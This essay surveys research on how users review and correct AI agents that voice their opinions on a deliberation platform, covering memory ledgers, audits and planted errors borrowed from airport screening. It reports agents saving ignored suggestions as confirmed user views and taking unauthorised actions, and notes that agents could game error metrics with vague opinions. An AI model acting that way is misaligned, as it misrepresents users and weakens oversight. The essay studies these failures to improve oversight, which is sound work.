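An agent can learn more from a correction if it works out the preference behind it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) proposes a method called CIPHER, which infers what people want from their edits to an agent's drafts, then applies those preferences when it writes new text. Users don't have to explain anything, because they would have made the edits anyway.

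CIPHER outperformed the methods it was compared with on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user. Gao and colleagues left tests with real people for future work. A simulated user is much easier to learn from than a person who edits in a hurry, misses many of the problems and sometimes changes their mind.

An edit can also have more than one explanation. The Habermolt user who replaced "essential" with "supporting" may think that AI infrastructure matters less than the agent claimed, may dislike strong claims on any subject, or may have found that sentence pompous. If the agent assumes a general dislike of strong claims, it will weaken the user's firm views on housing. Similar edits on several unrelated subjects would make a general dislike more likely, but a user who edits one opinion a year will never make enough of them.

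It therefore makes sense to let agents learn style from edits but have them ask before inferring a view. A preference for short sentences carries over safely from one topic to another, and a mistake about it does little harm. A new view, however, can change the user's vote in every deliberation where it is relevant. For example, after the user softens an opinion, the agent could ask, "Should I be this cautious only about AI, or about other subjects too?"

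### When the agent's suggestions become the user's views

When agents record their own conclusions, a guess can later be mistaken for something the user said. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well personal agents distinguish the two in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. The user accepts the proposal in one version and ignores it in another. When the next sales pitch arrives, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

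The researchers tried two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models. No combination handled both versions correctly in more than 21% of the pairs. When the agents saved an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time, which helps explain the low scores. Turning memory on made the agents carry out ignored proposals more often, by four to 14 percentage points.

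These percentages cover only proposals that the agents saved, so they don't show how often agents turn a passing suggestion into a fact. The conversations were also synthetic, but the same error could easily happen in a deliberation interview. An agent might ask, "So you'd accept a ban for under-13s?" and the user might reply by talking about her son's school. If the agent saves the ban as her view, Habermolt's risk score won't flag the opinions the agent writes from that entry.

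When a user corrects her agent and it drafts a rewrite, the draft suggests another view that she may accept, change or abandon. If she closes the page without accepting the draft, the platform shouldn't save it as her position. It also shouldn't treat an opinion as confirmed because she scrolled past it in a batch.

Chen and colleagues address this with a ledger kept alongside the ordinary memory. It records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation shows this. The software checks the ledger before any action with consequences. In tests with one memory system, this cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% with one model and from 44% to 8% with another. Agents still often failed to tell accepted proposals from ignored ones. Given an accepted and an ignored version of the same proposal, they got both right in 36% and 51%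 of pairs.

A memory entry on a deliberation platform could carry the same information, along with its date. The agent could then speak from entries in the user's own words without asking, and ask about the ones it had suggested itself. Suggestions that the user neither clearly accepted nor rejected are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues analysed real chatbot conversations and found that users ignored 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they agreed. A platform that required explicit consent for everything would have to ask about both groups, which would add to the review burden.

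### What happens when users confirm the memory

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what people gain from this extra work and how burdensome it feels. Their system of the same name lets programmers and coding agents manage a shared memory. The agent proposes new entries and flags old ones that conflict or seem out of date, but saves only the changes the programmer approves. Before each task, the agent lists the entries it plans to use. It cites them as it works, and the programmer can stop it to correct a misused entry. Afterwards, a separate check reports whether the agent followed, ignored or violated each entry.

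The researchers compared MemoSync with two common ways of handling an agent's memory in a study of 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. One group's agent managed its memory automatically. Another group shared an editable text file with the agent, much like Habermolt's memory. Everyone spent about two hours building parts of two web applications.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared text file |
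|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored content and what the user wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times the user inspected the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times the user approved or changed something | 25.3 | under 1 | under 1 |

MemoSync users did far more checking but didn't report a heavier workload or take detectably longer. They also judged more accurately whether the agent had applied a given entry. Their judgements were off by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, about half the error in the other groups.

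Participants given the shared text file could read and edit everything, yet they had the least accurate picture of what the agent remembered. The researchers suggest that people lost track of the file as it grew. This should worry Habermolt's designers, because it means that an editable memory isn't enough and users also need help finding the entries that matter for the opinion they're reviewing.

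Some of MemoSync's advantage may be less impressive than it looks. Participants rated how well the memory matched their wishes, and MemoSync users had often already approved the entries they rated, which may have made them more generous. When the researchers also counted whether each entry applied in the right places, such as one project or all of them, MemoSync was no longer significantly better than automatic memory. MemoSync also made extra model calls to select and check entries, which may have raised the programming scores without any help from the user. The study tested the whole system at once, so it can't show which parts helped.

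A bigger difference is that these programmers were present and had a task to finish, whereas a deliberation user has to come back specially. Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and one came closer to being an absent user. This developer gave the agent a task, went off to write a paper, and returned to find that the check had flagged an instruction the agent hadn't followed, which the developer would previously have missed.

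Several of the nine wanted fewer confirmations. One had told the agent how to name variables and saw no reason to approve the resulting memory entry as well. This fits Chen and colleagues' distinction between what users say and what agents suggest. If the user says, "I support nuclear power", the agent can save her words without asking again. But it should ask her to confirm its conclusion that she would also support a particular new reactor.

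### How correcting an agent affects trust

Correcting an agent may also change how much people trust it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to check 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. All participants said whether the markings were right. One group also had to fix the mistakes and believed the system would learn from their corrections. The researchers had actually prepared the markings in advance, with 18 errors for each participant.

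The people who fixed mistakes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than the others did, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same during the session. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Participants had to correct every error, whereas users of a deliberation platform can choose what to fix.

In *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Honeycutt and colleagues cite this as a benefit of giving users control. It is compatible with the finding above, which concerns people's opinion of a system after they have repaired it many times, not their willingness to use one they can adjust. A user might sign up because she can correct her agent, then think less of it after finding five mistakes.

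The effect also seems to depend on what people are correcting. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended the face experiment, reusing some of the earlier data. People who fixed errors were more likely to think the system had got worse, although its accuracy never changed. Telling them it was learning made no difference. According to the abstract, fixing errors also lowered trust, but the analysis of this experiment found no significant difference in trust ratings.

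The researchers then used a more subjective task, in which people adjusted the list of words that best indicated a text's topic. Giving this kind of feedback did not lower trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the system was improving, although it wasn't.

Corrections on a deliberation platform can resemble either task. A user who finds that her agent argued against nuclear power has caught a plain error, like a box drawn around a tree instead of a face. Someone who changes "essential" to "supporting" is correcting a matter of degree, and may then believe that the agent understands them. This misplaced confidence is the greater danger for a platform that relies on review, because users who think their agent has improved have less reason to check it. Fell's participants already rated their agents too highly after helping to build them.

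After a correction, the platform could show the user an opinion the agent has written from the corrected memory on a related question, and ask whether it is right. This gives her some evidence of whether the agent has improved. It also shows her that the correction had an effect, which may make her more willing to correct the agent again. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people lost trust when someone asked for their input and then ignored it. A user who corrects her agent's view of nuclear power, then finds the old argument still published in another deliberation, could reasonably lose trust too.

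## Measuring whether people return and catch errors

A user corrects her agent only if the reminder arrives and she opens it, follows the link, judges the opinion, notices what is wrong and finishes the correction. The platform should measure each step separately.

### From the email to the correction

Suppose that 1,000 agents have each published one false opinion, and the platform emails each user about it. The rates below are invented.

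| Step | Share who continue from the previous step | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder delivered | 90% | 900 |
| Reminder opened | 40% | 360 |
| Review page reached | 25% | 90 |
| Opinion approved or rejected | 80% | 72 |
| Error caught | 50% | 36 |
| Correction applied | 75% | 27 |

Users correct 2.7% of the errors. More people drop out by not opening the email (540) than at any other step, but getting more people to follow the link inside it would help more, because only a quarter of those who open the email do so. Raising that share from 25% to 35% would bring corrections to about 38. A ten-point increase in the share of people who open the email would bring them to 34, and the same increase in the rate of catching errors would bring them to 32.

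Clicks can increase without any increase in corrections. Suppose a more alarming subject line doubles the number of people who reach the page to 180, but many are in a hurry and the share who catch the error falls to 25%. Of the 144 people who now decide, 36 catch the error and 27 correct it, the same numbers as before. Approvals of the false opinion triple, from 36 to 108.

Server logs cover most of the steps. Counts of opened emails are less reliable because some mail programs load images automatically, which can mark an email as opened when nobody has opened it. The platform should count a correction as applied only once it has reached the memory, the ranking and the text. Logs can't show whether a user caught an error because they don't record which opinions are wrong. Measuring that requires audits and planted errors.

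### What eight users out of 91 can establish

The share of Habermolt users who had ever revised an opinion, 8.8%, comes from so few people that chance could have moved it a good deal. A Wilson interval shows how much. If *p̂* is the observed share and *n* the number of users, the 95% interval contains every true rate *p* for which

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

For eight users out of 91, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4.5% to 16.4%. We would expect about four users to revise something if the true rate were 4.5%, and about 15 if it were 16.4%. Eight is just close enough to both counts to be consistent with either rate. The simpler method of adding and subtracting a margin gives 3.0% to 14.6%, but it works poorly for small shares.

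The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't correct for early users of a research platform, who may be unusually curious, or for recent users, who have had less time to revise. The share of users who return within 30 days of their first opinion, calculated only for those who joined at least 30 days ago, would be easier to compare across platforms. The platform should also count people rather than actions, because a few keen users can account for most of the actions.

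Testing an improvement takes many more users. Suppose a designer hopes that a new page will raise the return rate from 10% to 15%. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The two groups together would need about 1,360 users, but Habermolt had only 159 agents. Splitting its 91 users in half would give a good chance of detecting only a very large improvement, from 10% to about 33%. If such a small trial found no significant difference, the new page might still be much better.

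A micro-randomised trial gets more data from the same people, since 91 users provide 1,365 weekly observations in 15 weeks. It works well for testing emails, but not a page redesign that people need time to get used to.

### Auditing outputs that nobody reviewed

The platform can't tell from user-reported errors how many remain in outputs nobody has looked at. To estimate that number, it can audit a random sample of unreviewed outputs by asking the users concerned whether each one represents them.

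Suppose agents publish 1,000 opinions in a month, and users review 100 of them and correct 30. The platform samples 400 of the remaining 900 and gets answers about 120. Users say that 24 of those, or 20%, are wrong. If 20% of all 900 are wrong, they contain 180 errors, and users have corrected 30 of 210 errors, or 14%.

The Wilson interval for that 20% is 14% to 28%, but the 280 missing answers create much more uncertainty. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 6%, if all 280 opinions were right, to 76%, if all were wrong. The people who didn't answer may well have worse agents, because they have probably done less to correct them.

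The platform can choose 40 of the 280 at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by paying for an answer. Suppose all 40 respond and 16 report an error. At that 40% rate, there would be about 112 errors among the 280. Adding the 24 already found gives 136 errors in 400 opinions, or 34%. The unreviewed opinions would then contain about 306 errors, and the share corrected would fall from 14% to 9%.

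An audit doesn't have to grow with the platform, because 120 answers are about as informative for 90,000 opinions as for 900. Users should be able to correct any error they find during the audit, but the platform should record these corrections separately so that they don't raise the revision rate the audit is supposed to help interpret.

### Planted errors in airport screening

Audits still depend on users noticing what is wrong. Planting known errors among the review items measures how often they do. Anthropic's tester study did this with dangerous commands that could not run, and airports have used the method for decades.

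In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item and immediately learn whether it was a projection. They also get a message if they miss a projection (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

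They found that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 projections per screener, provided that the images weren't too easy. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the period.

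A user who reviews one opinion a week and sees a planted error every tenth time would see about five a year. Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of projections. Going from 100 to five gives

(0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 0.10

If users differed as much as screeners do, about 90% of the variation in their scores would be luck, so a platform cannot fairly label individual users as careless. It can still measure a group's catch rate. If 100 users each see one planted error and 60 catch it, the rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

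If users correct every error they catch, and they catch 60%, the 30 corrections imply 50 errors among the 100 reviewed opinions. If people answering the audit also miss 40% of errors, the other 900 opinions contain about 510 errors rather than 306. Users would then have corrected 30 of 560 errors, or about 5%.

Even that may be optimistic. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who did better on projections also did better on these tests, so the projections measured something useful. But they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible flaws in one in six projected images, although these had little effect on detection. A planted opinion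 that crudely reverses the user's view would likewise be easier to catch than a subtle omission.

Measuring only how many planted errors people catch would give a perfect score to a user who rejects everything. The platform should also include some opinions that are probably right, such as ones the user wrote recently, and check how often people reject them.

### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become much less accurate when targets seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss four times as large a share of the targets. Expert mammographers also did worse when cancers were rare, missing 30% of cancers during their normal work but only 12% of the same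 cancers when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe.

If the same happens in review, users will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Suppose errors fall from 20% of opinions to 2%, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. Among 1,000 reviewed opinions, missed errors still fall from 60 to 12. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't prove that the review page got worse.

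Participants in these experiments search hundreds of images in a row, so the results are only a loose guide to a weekly review of one opinion. But one cause of errors may apply to both. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and that they can catch these mistakes if they can change their last answer. An "undo" button that stays visible after an approval would let users do the same.

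Planted errors can themselves improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of ordinary trials. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials through one block, each with a T whose position they revealed after the student answered. The others got a separate run of 50 extra trials, half with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in ordinary trials, with no significant increase in false alarms. An earlier paper, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, found that a similar run of trials with frequent targets increased false alarms too.

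In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. People directed their attention towards the features they had come to expect, rather than inspecting more items. A platform that planted only overstated opinions could therefore teach users to look for overstatement and leave them no better at noticing omissions. Platforms should plant a variety of errors, based on faults that audits have found. The catch rate measured on a platform that plants errors may also be higher than the rate on one that doesn't.

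### Planting a false opinion safely

A planted opinion must never enter the live result, so the platform should create it only for the review page and keep it out of the published deliberation, the rankings, the agent's memory and any training data. The platform also shouldn't put the false claim in an email, because a user who reads only the subject line would never learn that it was a test.

As soon as the user answers, the page should reveal the planted error, show the real opinion, and ask about the real opinion separately. Similarly, when an airport screener spots a projected weapon, the machine removes it and the screener has to examine the bag again. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may otherwise assume a bag is safe once they know there is no projection in it. A deliberation user could likewise dismiss a real error as another test.

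Users should know that the platform plants errors, as the airport's screeners did, but not when. The platform can explain the practice during sign-up, let people opt out, and keep planted errors rare. Another reason for restraint is that a planted opinion could influence what a user thinks, since some of Fell's participants adopted their agents' answers.

The platform's operators also have to know that the planted opinion is false, and they can be reasonably sure only if the user has recently stated the opposite view. The method therefore tests attention on settled subjects and provides little evidence about errors on subjects the user has never discussed.

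A platform can test agents without taking up anyone's attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks they can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they admit it. A platform could also privately ask an agent for its user's opinion on a subject missing from the memory. Habermolt's instructions require the agent to say it has no clear position, so any other answer is a failure.

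### Warning signs in how people review

Platforms can also look for signs of inattention in ordinary use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex, a falling rate of disagreement, and users who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Faster reviews may only mean that people have learned where to look or that a redesign has made the page clearer. Slow reviews aren't proof of care either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a coloured T and periodically asked whether they had been thinking about something else. When their minds wandered, they were less accurate but took longer to decide that no target was present. A platform that treated long reviews as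 careful ones would therefore rate some distracted reviewers highly, along with people who left the page open while they were away.

Spending the same time on a hard item as on an easy one is more suspicious, but the platform has to judge difficulty by how hard the item is for that user. A committed supporter of nuclear power may need only a few seconds to judge a complicated opinion about reactor design, but much longer for a simple question about assisted dying.

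Fewer disagreements could mean that users have given up, or that their corrections have improved the agent. A random audit can help show which is happening. If the audited error rate has fallen as well, the agent has probably improved. If it hasn't, users are probably letting more errors through.

Requests for evidence are also hard to interpret, because a user who knows her own opinion may not need to see which memory the agent used. If the page already shows that memory beside the opinion, she has nothing to click. The platform could record more clicks by hiding the source behind a link, but that would make the page worse.

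Some organisations may nevertheless judge review by how often and how quickly users approve an agent's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms state how independently each agent works and under what conditions it is reliable. The claim about independence would fail if the approval logs showed "reflexive acceptance". But 100 approvals in a row, each after three seconds, could mean either that the agent writes short, accurate texts or that the user never reads them. Planting errors in the texts would help distinguish between these explanations.

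### Asking the same question twice

A user who rejects her agent's opinion may have had no stable view, and might have answered differently on another day. Asking people the same question twice, without showing them the agent's answer, gives an estimate of how often their answers change.

Suppose 200 users say whether they support new nuclear reactors, and 30 of them (15%) give a different answer two weeks later. Their agents, using memories recorded at the time of the first answer, disagree with the second answer in 60 cases (30%). Agents that had recorded every first answer perfectly would still have disagreed in 30 cases, so not all 60 disagreements should be counted as agent errors.

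The agents' own error rate isn't simply the remaining 15%, because some errors cancel out. An agent that wrongly recorded its user as an opponent will appear to be right if she has since become one. If *e* is the share of agents that got the first answer wrong, *s* is the share of users who switched, and the two are unrelated, the observed disagreement is *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Setting this to 0.30 with *s* = 0.15 gives

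*e* = (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.15) ≈ 0.21

About 21% of the agents misrepresented their user from the start. In practice, errors and switches may be related, because people with vague views are harder to represent and more likely to switch.

If people are asked the same question again after a day, many will remember their first answer and repeat it, but after six months some will have changed their minds for good reasons. A platform could ask one random group again after two weeks and another after six months. If 15% switch answers in the first group and 25% in the second, the 10-point difference gives a rough idea of how much opinion really changed.

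It is harder to find out why people's answers change. Low and colleagues point out that a change could come from reading the group's consensus statement, from something outside the platform, or from time passing. They say existing platforms can't yet separate these causes. Showing the statement to a random half of users before the second question would reveal its average effect, but not which individuals it persuaded.

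Repeated questions add to the review burden, so a small random sample of users should answer them on everyone's behalf. If a user keeps changing their answers on a subject, the agent should abstain or ask again before a binding vote.

### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how people review is a form of surveillance in a workplace, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Airports already judge screeners by whether they spot planted threats. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

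A deliberation platform's records could be more sensitive than an employer's. How long someone hesitated over an opinion on abortion, and whether they changed it, may reveal doubts they have never told anyone. The platform also shouldn't give less weight to the votes of people who seem inattentive, because attention scores are unreliable and the penalty would fall hardest on people with little time.

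Most of these measures don't require the platform to keep a record of each person. A few planted errors can't produce a reliable individual score, so the platform loses little by keeping only group totals and deleting individual results once the user has seen them. For repeated questioning, the platform must link two answers from the same person, but it can delete the link after comparing them. Users should be able to refuse any of this and still correct their agents.

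Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). If a platform rewards its staff for the number of revisions users make, staff have no reason to make agents more accurate, since more errors give users more to correct. A target for the return rate encourages staff to send alarming emails. Users who know that the platform times their reviews can wait before pressing "approve".

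A better main target is the number of uncorrected errors per 1,000 published opinions, estimated from random audits. Staff can reduce it by making agents more accurate, bringing users back, or helping them catch and correct more errors. But they could also reduce it by having agents publish opinions too vague for anyone to reject. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows more signs of fatigue, and a platform could track vagueness in the same way. The platform could also show users their agent's opinion beside one written for someone with the opposite view, without labels, and ask which is theirs. If they can't tell, the opinion is too vague to represent them, even if they would have approved it. Someone outside the team should draw the audit sample so that the team can't choose which opinions are audited.
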